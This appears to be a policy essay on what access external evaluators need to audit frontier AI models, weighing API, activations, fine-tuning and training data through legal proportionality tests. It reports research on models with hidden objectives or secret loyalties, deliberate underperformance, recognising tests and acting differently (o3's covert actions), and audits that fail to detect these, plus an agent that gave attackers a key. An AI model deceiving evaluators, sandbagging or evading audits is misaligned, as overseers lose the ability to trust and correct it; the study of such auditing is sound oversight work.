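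### Cheap tests first, and when to stop

Mougan and colleagues suggest that evaluators begin with cheap, minimally intrusive tests, such as multiple-choice questions. They would move on to more demanding tests if the results were inconclusive or suggested a higher risk, or if the model scored too well for the test to be useful. In the case study, the regulator might require HonestCyberEval first and add BountyBench or CyberGym only if there were signs of danger. Applied to access, the same procedure would give evaluators an API first, and access to the model's internals only if testing through the API left the question unanswered.

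The Code has a similar arrangement. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code that covers evaluations, providers run "lighter-touch" tests throughout a model's life and test more deeply depending on the results.

This procedure works only if a model that fails a cheap test lacks the skill. On the smaller version of CyberGym, GPT-5 solved 7.7% of the tasks with minimal reasoning and 22.0% when Wang and colleagues let it reason longer. Another OpenAI model, o4-mini, did badly partly because it kept stopping to ask the user for confirmation. A model might also fail on purpose, a possibility METR could not rule out when it tested o3.

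The Code requires full evaluations to guard against such misleading failures but exempts the lighter tests. Providers must still carry out a full risk assessment before they put the model on the market, which makes the exemption less dangerous.

The evaluators stop when they have enough confidence in their estimate of the risk. Mougan and colleagues give considerable weight to continuing until then. They draw on the precautionary principle, which allows EU authorities to act against a possible danger before scientists can say how large it is. In the invented example, this would favour D if C left serious doubt about the model's hacking skill.

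Precaution also has limits. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000), which the article cites, requires authorities to first identify a potential danger and assess the evidence as fully as possible. Their measures must be proportionate to their chosen level of protection, and they must review them as the science improves. In some cases, authorities may make the producer supply the missing evidence.

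The 2000 document also calls the choice of an acceptable level of risk "eminently political". Deciding what counts as "adequate confidence" is political too, because how sure the evaluators need to be depends on how much risk the public should bear.

### How the article treats access

The article mentions the need "to access sensitive model components" only once, as an example of intrusiveness, and offers no scale for comparing kinds of access. A regulator couldn't use it to decide whether fine-tuning is more intrusive than studying activations, or how much more intrusive it is to hand over a copy of the weights than to let evaluators work with them on the provider's computers. The Code doesn't rank kinds of access either, though it lists activations and gradients among the things evaluators may need and tells providers to consider the security risks.

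The case study doesn't fill this gap, because evaluators can run all three benchmarks with black-box access. It compares burdens of money and labour, and $3,000 is trivial for a frontier provider. BSA objected to the Commission's draft rules because it was worried about the model weights, not the cost of running a benchmark.

Deeper access could still have made the results more informative. In BountyBench, OpenAI's coding agent running o3 refused on safety grounds 14.1% of the time. With a version of the model that doesn't refuse, evaluators would have measured its skill more accurately. The benchmark would therefore need a separate curve on the graph for each level of access.

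Placing access on the graph also requires a common unit of burden. Suppose two evaluations are equally informative, but one needs the weights for two days and the other needs only an API and six weeks of staff time. Unless someone can say how many weeks of staff time equal a given risk of theft, neither can be shown to be less burdensome, so both pass the necessity step. Researchers have begun to measure how far other resources can replace deeper access, which may settle some of these comparisons and leave the rest to the balancing step.

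For that step, the article lists considerations but gives no formula for combining them. Mougan and colleagues say the final choice requires "a scientifically grounded normative judgment". They ask researchers who develop evaluations to publish each evaluation's burden and effectiveness alongside those of the alternatives, which would at least make dominated options easier to spot.

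## Choosing an aim and testing whether access serves it

Like the Commission's "systemic risk", an aim as broad as "to assess safety" can justify almost any request for access. If the aim is instead to find out whether the model conceals an objective it acquired in training, an evaluator can justify asking to study the activations or read the fine-tuning data, but not to test how well the provider's filters block questions about pathogens. The choice of aim determines much of the result, because the suitability step tests only whether access helps to achieve the aim the parties chose.

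### Wording the aim

Applied to AI models, the Canadian rule against redescribing the means as the aim would require the aim to be a question that more than one method could answer. Without that rule, whoever words the aim could also decide the outcome. A provider that wants to offer only an API could define the aim as finding out how the model answers its users, and an evaluator who wants the activations could define it as examining how the model represents honesty internally. Both aims already specify the access. "Does this model conceal an objective?" meets the requirement, because an evaluator could talk to the model, read its training data or study its activations to answer it.

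The rule doesn't stop either side from choosing a convenient question. A provider might prefer to test how politely the model treats rude users, for which API access is enough, rather than whether it has hidden objectives. The parties can limit this by naming the decision that depends on the answer. If the provider plans to let the model work unsupervised on its own research, a hidden objective could do serious damage, and an evaluation that doesn't look for one is incomplete. The parties may still disagree about which decisions matter, but they will at least be discussing how the provider plans to use the model.

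The wording also affects how much an evaluator learns from the same access. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained versions of an open model, Qwen-2.5, to encourage users with extreme views to commit acts such as sabotage when this would benefit a particular politician. The models behaved normally with everyone else. They then tested five black-box auditing techniques, varying how much the auditor knew beforehand. The techniques detected nothing when the auditor knew only that models can have hidden objectives or secret loyalties, or when the auditor also knew what kind of user set off the behaviour. Once the auditor knew which politician to ask about, the detection rate ranged from 0% to 17%, depending on the technique and the model. A more specific question helped, but most attempts still failed, and a real evaluator may not know whom to suspect.

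A specific question can also distract an evaluator from other problems. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) had an AI agent investigate 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. In some runs the agent could read the results of an automated tool whose standard scenarios mostly concern serious sabotage. With those results, it recognised models that defer to users' mistakes in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 without them. But it recognised models that withhold information to protect animals in only 37 runs, down from 60. The agent tended to follow the tool's leads and asked the models fewer questions of its own.

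An evaluation may need an open aim, such as finding out whether the model conceals anything, as well as a list of specific suspicions. It helps to state the two separately in the request, because they can justify different kinds of access.

### The auditing game

In 2024, the case for deeper access rested mostly on the techniques it made possible, such as those Casper and colleagues listed. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, gave a longer list of the same kind. These lists show what an evaluator could try, but not how often the techniques work. To measure that, researchers have trained models to hide something and asked other people or models to find it.

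The best-known experiment of this kind is the auditing game that Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran in 2025. They trained a model to aim for high scores from a reward model, a program that scores answers during training, even where those scores reflected one of 52 flaws in the program. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective.

Sheshadri and colleagues recount that three of the four teams found the model's objective. The successful teams had the weights and the training data, while the team that failed had only an API, a contrast Goyal and colleagues also draw. Simply asking the model about its objective didn't work. *Diff Mining* (2026), a paper on detecting what a model learned in fine-tuning, notes that tens of researcher-hours were not enough for every team to succeed.

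The game is good evidence that weights and training data together can help uncover a hidden objective. It is weaker evidence that API access is not enough, because only one team was limited to an API and it may have been unlucky or less skilled. The game also doesn't show whether the weights or the training data mattered more, since the successful teams had both, so it offers little guidance to a provider willing to grant only one of them.

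### When an interface does as well

Later experiments are less favourable to studying a model's internals. In AuditBench, the agent identified the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0%. It was a black-box tool in which a second model wrote varied opening passages for the target model to continue.

White-box tools, which use a model's activations, helped with some models and hurt with others. Sheshadri and colleagues had trained all the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. Among models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% after the weaker training but lowered it by 3.5 percentage points after the stronger training. One tool altered the activations to make a model more honest, but the model then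 often admitted to faults it didn't have, and the agent wasted time on them.

For one behaviour, a bias against regulating AI, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs by chatting, in 8 with a sparse autoencoder (a tool that breaks activations down into recognisable concepts), and in 15 with the best black-box tools. The sparse autoencoder's improvement over chatting is therefore not a strong argument for access to activations, since the best black-box tools did better without it.

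The black-box tools had most of their advantage on models that had learned from documents. On the hardest models, which had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confession, no tool of either kind improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 points. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly weak model by the standards of late 2026, and a stronger agent or a human specialist might make better use of the activations.

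*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for models that concealed a secret, such as a hidden word or the user's gender. When the auditor could write the beginning of the model's reply, the rest of the reply revealed the secret more than 90% of the time in two of three settings. Methods based on activations generally helped, but less. This ranking may not last, since *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations that matched or beat the best black-box methods on two of three secret-keeping tasks.

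Two other comparisons suggest that access to internals gives little or no advantage. Parrack and colleagues tested probes, which are simple classifiers used to detect a property such as deception from a model's activations. Goyal and colleagues report that the probes only weakly outperformed black-box detectors. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) looked for differences in behaviour between two models. Having a language model compare the two models' outputs worked about as well as using a sparse autoencoder.

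However, the "black-box" methods in these experiments often require more access than a customer would get. Cywiński and colleagues apply the term to any method that only puts text into a model and reads what comes out, including writing the start of the model's reply or having the model write the user's side of the conversation, which they call non-standard. A provider that gives evaluators only its ordinary chat interface may be preventing them from using some of the methods with the best results. An evaluator could ask for full control over the text the model receives, a much smaller request than access to the weights.

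Some evidence also supports grey-box access. *Diff Mining* compares the scores that a fine-tuned model and its original version give to possible next words, which can reveal the purpose of the fine-tuning. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that a small amount of further training can expose a hidden behaviour even if the evaluator doesn't know what triggers it. Nobody has yet compared this second method with other ways of auditing a model, so it may work no better than questioning the model well in conversation.

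### Artificial secrets

In all these experiments, researchers planted a behaviour in the model, and planted behaviours may be unusually easy to find. For *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models to have harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines in any military conversation. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. How well the white-box techniques worked still depended heavily on the training method. The most realistic method, which mixed the quirk into the model's normal training, often made the quirk harder to find.

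Cywiński and colleagues had the same problem. In an early version of their study, white-box methods were unrealistically good at finding the secret word because the models had been trained almost entirely on material related to their secrets. Adding unrelated conversations to the training data removed much of the effect.

The auditing game also used a planted objective, so its result may overstate what the same access would reveal about a frontier model. But this limitation doesn't show that API access is enough. A hidden objective that arises by accident during a long training run might be harder to find by any method, including conversation.

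### Deliberate underperformance

A model might also hide its abilities, which evaluators call sandbagging. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, studied this at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. One team prepared five models, two of which did worse on some tests than they could have. The other three did not sandbag, but the team gave them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the investigators.

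The investigating team first spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, varying the prompts and probing the activations. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly labelling all three honest models as sandbaggers. A probe picked up signs of deception in a sandbagging model, but probes also gave false positives on the odd habits. The team then got up to 80 more hours and permission to train the models, and classified two of the five correctly, slightly below the average of 2.5 expected from random guessing.

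Fine-tuning was much more useful than this score suggests. After training on a single correct answer to a test question, the sandbagging models showed their full ability. Some honest models also improved, so the team couldn't tell the two kinds apart.

Whether fine-tuning access passes the suitability step depends on the aim. Fine-tuning works well if the evaluator wants to know how dangerous the model could be, because it doesn't matter much whether the model's performance improves because it stops deceiving or through ordinary learning. If the evaluator wants to know whether the model is deceiving its developers, fine-tuning provides only a clue. The first aim is easier to achieve and is often enough for deciding whether to release the model. The second matters more for deciding whether to trust the model with the company's own systems.

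Taylor and colleagues warn that their result might not carry over to models that sandbag for reasons of their own. They trained their models to do badly unless the prompt contained a password, and models trained this way may be easier to restore to full performance.

### Models that recognise a test

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (May 2026) makes the most detailed recent case for access to activations. It is about evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it and to behave differently as a result. A deceptive model with this ability could pass every test and misbehave after release.

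Evaluators usually look for evaluation awareness in the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but a model may recognise a test without saying so in that reasoning. Apollo cites Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, in which the written reasoning revealed awareness in 0.8% of cases, while methods that read the model's activations detected unspoken awareness in 6.5%. Apollo also describes an experiment it ran with OpenAI on o3. When the researchers removed o3's remarks about being tested, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such remarks in another set of runs, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

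Apollo concludes that external evaluators need, at a minimum:

- the model's full written reasoning
- fine-tuning
- versions with fewer safeguards
- the relevant tools
- activations

If a provider can suppress a model's awareness of tests by altering its activations, Apollo wants outside evaluators to be able to do the same, but it doesn't ask for a copy of the weights.

Two kinds of evidence support its diagnosis. The UK AI Security Institute asked two Claude models, after an interaction, whether it had been a test. The newer model, Opus 4.6, recognised tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5, but mentioned them unprompted less often (2.3% compared with 11.0%). Asking the question required no access to activations, though a model's later answer doesn't prove what it noticed during the interaction.

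The other evidence comes from *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026), which used probes on six open models. The best probe for each model scored above 0.7 at telling test questions from real users' messages, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, although at least 93.9% of the models' outputs showed no sign of awareness. But test questions differ from ordinary messages in subject and style, so a probe could separate them even if the model had no awareness of being tested.

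Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) got around this difficulty in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. They trained a model to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it believed it was in a test, and not to mention tests in its reasoning. The sign gave them a record of the model's belief for each answer. They then tried ten probes and two other families of methods on the activations from before the sign appeared. None reliably detected the model's awareness, even though the model relied on fairly obvious cues.

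This is a serious problem for anyone who wants activations to find out whether a model recognized a particular test as a test. Anthropic's figure of 6.5% could be too high or too low, because nobody has a comparable record for Mythos Preview. But Donnelly and colleagues studied only one artificial model and built their detectors on the version that existed before its special training, so methods fitted to the model itself might do better.

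Apollo's argument is stronger if the aim is to learn whether awareness of being tested changes the model's behaviour. The o3 experiment tested this, and it required the ability to edit the model's written reasoning, not its activations. Anthropic altered the activations of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview to suppress this awareness and saw some increase in certain kinds of misbehaviour. An evaluator can run either experiment without being able to detect awareness in every answer.

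The size of the effect varies. Donnelly and colleagues cite work by Knecht and colleagues in which adding or removing remarks about tests had at most a small effect on open models' answers. Apollo advises evaluators to assume that awareness always materially distorts black-box results. This is a sensible precaution, but it goes further than the evidence.

### Training data

There is much less evidence that access to training data helps. Charnock and colleagues expect fuller disclosure, up to supervised searches of the data, to help evaluators predict which dangerous skills a model has learned. This is plausible, but they don't measure the benefit.

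Lamerton and Roger mixed examples that taught loyalty to the politician into ordinary conversations, drew 100 conversations at random from each mixture, and asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to rate how concerning they were. When the harmful examples made up 12.5% of the data, 5 of the 7 conversations given the highest rating were harmful. When they made up about 3%, 1 of the 3 conversations given the highest rating was harmful. Black-box techniques applied to models trained with these mixtures succeeded at most 3.3% of the time, even when the auditor knew the politician's name.

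The result is encouraging despite the tiny numbers, because one suspicious conversation would be enough to start an investigation. But it concerns fine-tuning data, and a frontier model's main training data is far larger. Lamerton and Roger add that an attacker could write training examples that look innocent.

No experiment described here compares a team that has only the training data with a team that has only the weights. This may be partly because outsiders seldom see training data. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes access to both model internals and training data as highly limited, but likely to be necessary for some high-stakes questions.

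A request for training data can still pass the suitability step if the test requires only, as in Canada, that the measure may reasonably be expected to help. It might fail under Mougan and colleagues' stricter version, which requires a minimum informational value, because there is so little evidence that the data would meet that requirement.

In the table below, "no evidence" means that none of these experiments measured the benefit. The access might still be useful.

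| Evaluation question | Least access shown to help | Activations | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model conceal any objective? | Black-box, with control over how the model's text begins | Help with some models, hinder with others | Helped in the auditing game, but only together with weights |
| Does the model secretly serve a particular person? | Black-box, if the evaluator knows whom to suspect; most attempts fail | No evidence | Screening found harmful examples, in very small samples |
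| How capable is the model at its best? | Fine-tuning on one correct answer | No clear evidence | No evidence |
| Is the model underperforming on purpose? | Nothing reliable; fine-tuning did best | Detected a real case but raised false alarms | No evidence |
| Did the model recognise this test? | Nothing reliable | Conflicting results | No evidence |
| Does recognising a test change its behaviour? | Ability to edit its written reasoning | Altering them changed behaviour somewhat | No evidence |
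| How does one model's behaviour differ from another's? | Black-box access to both | About as useful as outputs | No evidence |

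## Looking for a less intrusive way to learn the same thing

Access that helps answer a question may still be more than the question requires. The necessity step compares each option with the alternatives, and an option fails if another is at least as informative and less intrusive. For example, an evaluator who only wants to know why a model refuses a question doesn't need the activations if a page of system prompt explains the refusal. An option that passes is on the Pareto frontier. US courts apply a related rule in lawsuits, where they must limit a demand for evidence if a less burdensome source is available.

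### When the milder option reveals slightly less

Few cases are as clear as the system prompt. An evaluator who holds the weights can do everything an interface allows and more, so the weights will usually be at least slightly more informative. On a strict reading of necessity, a request fails only if a less intrusive option would be equally informative, so a request for the weights will usually pass, even if the additional experiments would probably find nothing. Read this way, the necessity step rejects almost no requests and leaves nearly every hard decision to balancing.

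Ignoring the difference in information between the options would be worse. Every request for access would then fail, because a less intrusive option always exists, such as reading the provider's press releases.

Canadian judges take a middle position and can accept a milder measure as an alternative even if it serves the aim somewhat less fully. *Alberta v. Hutterian Brethren of Wilson Colony* (2009), a Supreme Court of Canada case, concerned Alberta's requirement that every driving licence carry a photograph. Members of a religious colony objected because they believe the Bible forbids them to have their picture taken, and they proposed licences without a photograph, marked as not valid for identification. The court warned against defining the aim so exactly that no alternative could meet it. The colony still lost on this step because the majority thought its proposal would seriously weaken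 the province's protection against identity theft.

Under the Canadian version, a provider could defeat a request for an AI model's weights by offering an interface that reveals nearly as much, but not by offering an alternative that misses the main thing the evaluator is looking for.

Bilchitz (2014), in *Necessity and proportionality*, proposes a moderate version of the step that avoids both extremes. The judge lists the possible alternatives, keeps those that achieve the aim in a real and substantial way, and works out how severely each would affect the right. The judge then decides whether any of them is preferable overall, which involves some balancing of lost effectiveness against greater protection. This balancing is narrower than the fourth step because it only compares the alternatives with one another. In the fourth step, the judge decides whether the chosen measure is worth its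 harm at all.

The European Court of Human Rights went further in James (1986), a case about an English law that let long-term tenants buy their homes from the landlord. According to Christoffersen (2013), in *Human Rights as Balancing Tools*, the court did not require strict necessity and treated the existence of alternatives as one factor among others. Dekhuijzen and De Hert (2025), in *Clarifying the Necessity Requirement in Proportionality Testing*, point out that legal scholars still disagree about whether a measure has to be the least intrusive one or just less intrusive than others.

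An evaluator and a provider can choose among these versions, and a moderate one seems best, since the strict one would hardly ever change the outcome. But they may later disagree about what counts as "nearly as informative". Medical researchers have the same problem when they compare a gentler treatment with a stronger one, so they decide before the trial how much worse the gentler one can do and still be acceptable. The evaluator and provider could also agree on a margin in advance, if they had some idea of how much information the less intrusive option loses.

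### Trading access for queries and computing power

Goyal and colleagues have measured that loss for three audit tasks. Earlier studies mostly compared one level of access with another, but Goyal's team varied access, the number of queries and computing power together to see whether more of one can make up for less of another.

In their experiments, the auditor is a probe, a small neural network that receives the information allowed at each level of access and produces a verdict, such as how likely a reply is to be a lie. A larger probe represents more computing power. The probe first receives only the model's answer, then also the model's numerical score for that answer, and then also the activations of the model's hidden layers, the successive stages in which it processes an input. The layers are added starting with the one closest to the output and moving back towards the input.

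They trained a separate probe for every combination of the three resources, tested it on unseen cases, and repeated this 64 times with different random choices. Combinations with the same score form a level curve, like a line of equal height on a map. If one curve runs from deep access with few queries to shallow access with many, the auditor can use more queries in place of deeper access. If deeper access leaves the score unchanged, the audit doesn't need it.

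In the simplest task, which concerned fairness, the probe estimated how differently a model treats two groups. If a model approves 60% of applications from one group and 40% from the other, the gap is 0.20. The researchers trained 1,650 small models with gaps of various sizes and let the probe see between 4 and 100 answers at a time. A larger probe reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 once the probe was fairly large, but deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap is a property of the model's answers, so an auditor can measure it by collecting enough of them. A request for activations would be hard to defend here under any of the looser versions of necessity.

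In the manipulation task, a dishonest developer answers the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. For example, a bank could report the decision on one loan applicant as the decision on another. The researchers chose the substitute to be hard to spot, and tested whether a probe could tell false reports from honest ones across 1,500 small models.

They scored the probe by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that it gives a randomly chosen manipulated response a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

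With yes-or-no answers alone, the AUROC stayed at about 0.50, regardless of the number of queries or the size of the probe. Adding the numerical score behind each answer raised it by 0.08 on average. The hidden layer closest to the output added another 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer closest to the input 0.05. Queries beyond about 100 per model helped little. Answers alone therefore can't replace deeper access for this question, and the request passes even a generous version of the necessity step.

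The result matters because a provider that runs the interface could alter what the evaluator receives. The provider could also fake the activations, but that is harder because it would have to keep many layers consistent.

The third task was to detect lies told by four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. A user asked whether a statement was true, and a hidden instruction told the model either to answer honestly or to deceive. The probe saw the question and the reply but not the instruction. The table gives average AUROC scores. The figure for 100 transcripts without a hidden layer is approximate.

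| Labelled transcripts | No hidden layer | Hidden layer closest to the output |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 3,000 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

Thirty times as many transcripts nearly made up for the missing hidden layer. The probe scored 0.90 without the layer and 0.92 with it, which means that out of every 100 pairs of a lie and an honest reply, it put 10 in the wrong order instead of 8. The hidden layer is still necessary on the strict reading, but it might not be on the Canadian reading, because the transcripts achieve most of the same aim.

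But this comparison applies only if getting the hidden layer limits the evaluator to 100 transcripts. If 3,000 are available either way, the choice is between 0.90 without the layer and 0.98 with it, so withholding the layer means five times as many wrongly ordered pairs. A provider that offers more queries instead of activations will naturally point to the smaller difference, but the larger one is relevant unless something prevents the evaluator from having both the queries and the activations.

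Each further layer added 0.01 or less, so a provider could reasonably grant access to only one hidden layer for this task. This isn't a general rule, because the layer closest to the input was useful for detecting manipulation. A probe 25 times as large added at most 0.035.

The value of access also depended on the model. Using only the text of the replies, the probe scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma, and full access added 0.08. On Mistral it scored 0.78, and full access added 0.21. Mistral was also the only model where more transcripts could make up for not having access to the hidden layers. An agreement that sets the level of access from results on one model may therefore give too little or too much access to the next.

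### Lies the probe hadn't seen

These scores are for the kind of lie the probes were trained on. Goyal and colleagues also tested the probes on three other kinds of lie. In the first, a model denies knowing an answer because the user has mentioned a harmful purpose. In the second, it picks a wrong multiple-choice answer for the same reason. In the third, it describes itself as the opposite of what it normally says it is.

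With the most data and full access, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On the wrong multiple-choice answers, the probes for Llama and Mistral were no better than guessing (0.49 and 0.47). Training on more transcripts often worsened the results on new lies, probably because the probe learned peculiarities of the lies it was trained on, such as traces of the instruction to deceive.

For the multiple-choice lies, the probe scored highest with a summary of the log-probabilities, and its scores fell modestly as it received hidden layers. The less intrusive access was also more informative in that experiment, so access to the hidden layers would fail the necessity step even on the strict reading. This result is unusual and depends on the probes used. A better probe or another method might extract more from the same access and reverse it.

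An evaluator who suspects a frontier model of deception usually has no labelled examples of how it deceives. The 0.67 is therefore probably a better guide than the 0.98 to how well this kind of detector would perform, and both sides should be careful about using results from familiar kinds of lies to settle a dispute over access.

The study also didn't test access to weights or training data, which are among the most disputed kinds, so its results don't show whether more queries could replace fine-tuning or a search of the training data. The language-model experiments used ready-made transcripts, whereas a human evaluator would choose each question based on the last answer. Choosing questions this way could make shallow access more useful than it appears from the scores.

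### Keeping the access and adding safeguards

A provider can also make access less intrusive by allowing the same experiments under safer conditions, for example by keeping the weights on its own servers. If the evaluator can do everything there that it would have done with a copy, the request for a copy fails even under the strict version of this step. The strict version therefore has the most effect when applied to safeguards.

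How much risk they remove depends on the risks of each kind of access. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, rated these for RUSI, a British defence think tank, after workshops and consultations with 39 experts. "High" means that the access is a main way of carrying out the threat, "medium" that it helps considerably, and "low" that it contributes little or indirectly. These are some of their ratings:

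| What the evaluator can do | Theft of the model | Rebuilding it from know-how | Tampering | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send queries | Medium | Low | Not rated | High | Low |
| Read the internals | High | Medium | Not rated | Medium | High |
| Change the internals | Medium | Not rated | High | High | Medium |
| See training data | Not rated | High | Medium | Low | High |

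Not every risk increases with the depth of access. Queries get a medium rating for theft because someone can train a copycat model on many answers, a technique called distillation. Replacing activations with more queries therefore reduces one risk and slightly increases another, although 3,000 transcripts would be very few for copying a frontier model.

Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative. Google supported the project, and the framework doesn't cover access by regulators. A more serious limitation for the necessity step is that the framework rates activations and weights together in one row. The rating for theft is high mainly because someone could copy the weights, which an evaluator who receives only activations can't do directly. A provider shouldn't cite that rating against a request for activations alone.

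#### Internals through an interface

The smallest change to current practice is an interface that, besides answers, lets the evaluator see the model's activations and perhaps alter them. The weights stay with the provider, which removes the simplest way to steal a model. The evaluator may still learn about the model's architecture, and anyone who steals the evaluator's login can use the interface. Hurel and colleagues recommend hardware security keys and credentials that expire automatically, which are cheap and take away almost none of the information available to the evaluator.

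The evaluator mainly gives up privacy. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out that each side wants to protect something from the other: the provider its model, and the evaluator its test questions and methods. The dispute over logging the Commission's tests is an example of this conflict.

A provider that has seen the test questions could train the next model on them, deliberately or by accident. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars detected an emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and ran more cleanly until it was over. An AI company wouldn't need its model to detect a test, because the company normally knows when one is taking place and controls the model throughout.

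Some providers offer not to keep records of what customers send, but outsiders have no clear way to verify this. The makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions and kept their fully private set away from the company's servers. One proposed interface for auditors would be more restrictive, requiring the provider to read and approve all of the auditor's code before running it. An evaluator who has to explain every experiment in advance may leave out the most revealing ones.

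Letting the provider watch has some advantages. After an early audit by METR's predecessor, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known their approach. An evaluator can get much of this benefit by asking for technical help without showing the provider the questions.

#### Work on the provider's premises

Evaluators can also work at the provider's offices, on machines the provider supplies and monitors. This makes it harder to copy files and easier to withdraw access. The evaluators will still remember what they saw, and may later use it at a competitor. Companies considering a merger handle this with "clean teams", people who see the other side's secrets but take no part in decisions where those secrets would create a conflict. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests using clean teams for AI too. An evaluator could keep staff who have studied one company's training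 methods away from its rivals' models for a year.

That is a strain on a small organisation with few specialists. Travel and unfamiliar tools also take time, and *Frontier AI Auditing* roughly estimates that even a basic audit lasting a few weeks to a few months costs $300,000 to $600,000. The provider's monitoring creates the same privacy problem as an interface. Working in the provider's building can make it worse, because staff can see which questions interest the visitors.

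In 2025, Tlaie and Farrell described on-site evaluation as the preferred format but not yet feasible. It has since become feasible at least on a small scale, as three outside researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in 2026. Working on site does not guarantee deep access, however, as those researchers couldn't query the main model they were investigating.

#### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer chip whose contents even the machine's owner can't normally read. In principle, the provider puts in the model, the evaluator puts in the test, and only the agreed results come out. This would protect both sides better than giving the evaluator an interface or having them work at the provider's office, because the provider wouldn't see the test questions and the evaluator wouldn't see the model's weights.

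Attackers can sometimes infer an enclave's secrets from signals such as a chip's timing or power use, and the agreed results may themselves be sensitive. Enclaves also work best when the evaluator knows in advance what to run. An investigator who sees something suspicious in the activations and wants to try something else would need either a new approval for each step or a permission so broad that it would weaken the protection.

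So far the technology has had only small trials. OpenMined, a developer of privacy software, has tested it with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that the tests used small models that weren't in commercial use. A proof of concept that Bucknall and colleagues discuss could only run benchmarks, and it revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator. A provider can't yet offer an enclave as an equally informative alternative for open-ended work on a frontier model, though it may soon be the best option for a fixed set of secret questions.

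#### Vetting and confidentiality

Providers can also choose evaluators they trust and bind them by contract. Background checks and penalties for leaks make deliberate misuse less likely without restricting any experiment. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes what such measures involve. Only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model can see its outputs, and everyone refers to the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda". New staff practise deflecting sensitive questions in mock interviews and learn less obvious rules, for example that even confirming they don't have access to a model can reveal information.

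This disadvantages the public as well as METR. Outside official communications, METR's staff avoid sweeping claims, such as saying that no company has a model that can do a certain task. The people who know the most about unreleased models can therefore contribute less to public debate about them. METR does let staff make specific points based on public information, such as what a company's safety policy leaves out.

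Contracts and vetting do little against honest mistakes. In March 2026, attackers stole a key from METR that let them use publicly available models, according to METR (2026). A researcher had put an AI-written app online, and a flaw in it silently switched off the login. The attackers asked an AI agent on the system for the key, and the agent gave it to them. METR took three weeks to notice, partly because large and erratic usage is normal for an evaluator, and by then the attackers had used about $600,000 worth of computing credits.

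In May, METR accidentally exposed a database through its public website. The database was supposed to contain nothing sensitive but included some outputs from restricted models. Hackers were probing METR's systems at the time and had tried the faulty page, but METR found no sign that they discovered the flaw. An independent security researcher found it and reported it.

METR's internal barriers limited the damage in March, because the researcher had no access to unreleased models. METR has since hired a head of security and separated its public websites from its internal systems. But METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so a break-in at one evaluator could now affect four providers. That is a reason to keep the weights with each provider, however trustworthy the evaluator is.

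Evaluators also have to contain the models they test. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, gave models a fictional target whose name matched a real website. Semafor reports that Irregular has since cut off internet access for the models it tests until it has a better way to contain them. This protects outsiders but makes the tests less realistic.

Safeguards work better in combination. An interface keeps the weights from leaving the provider, vetting reduces the chance that someone will misuse the interface, and expiring credentials limit how long a stolen login is useful. Each safeguard added for the provider's benefit can also slow the evaluator down, so the comparison should include the safeguard and its effect on the results. If monitoring lets the provider learn the test questions, the monitored option isn't equally informative, even if it formally gives the same access.

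### Who has to show that an alternative is good enough

*Alberta v Hutterian Brethren of Wilson Colony* (2009), from the Centre for Constitutional Studies, explains that Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms permits a limit on a right only if the limit can be "demonstrably justified". If the same rule applied to access, the evaluator would have to show that no milder option works well enough.

The evaluator often can't do that, because it can find out what this model's activations reveal only by studying them. Goyal and colleagues' method has the same limitation. It requires every level of access as well as the correct answers, and they intend it for researchers in a controlled setting, not for working auditors. The provider can run such a comparison on its own model, but it has an interest in the result and can choose which tasks to include.

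Putting the whole burden on the provider would also be unfair. The provider would have to prove that deeper access could not reveal anything important, which nobody can prove about a frontier model. An evaluator could then request full access and prevail simply because the provider could not meet that burden.

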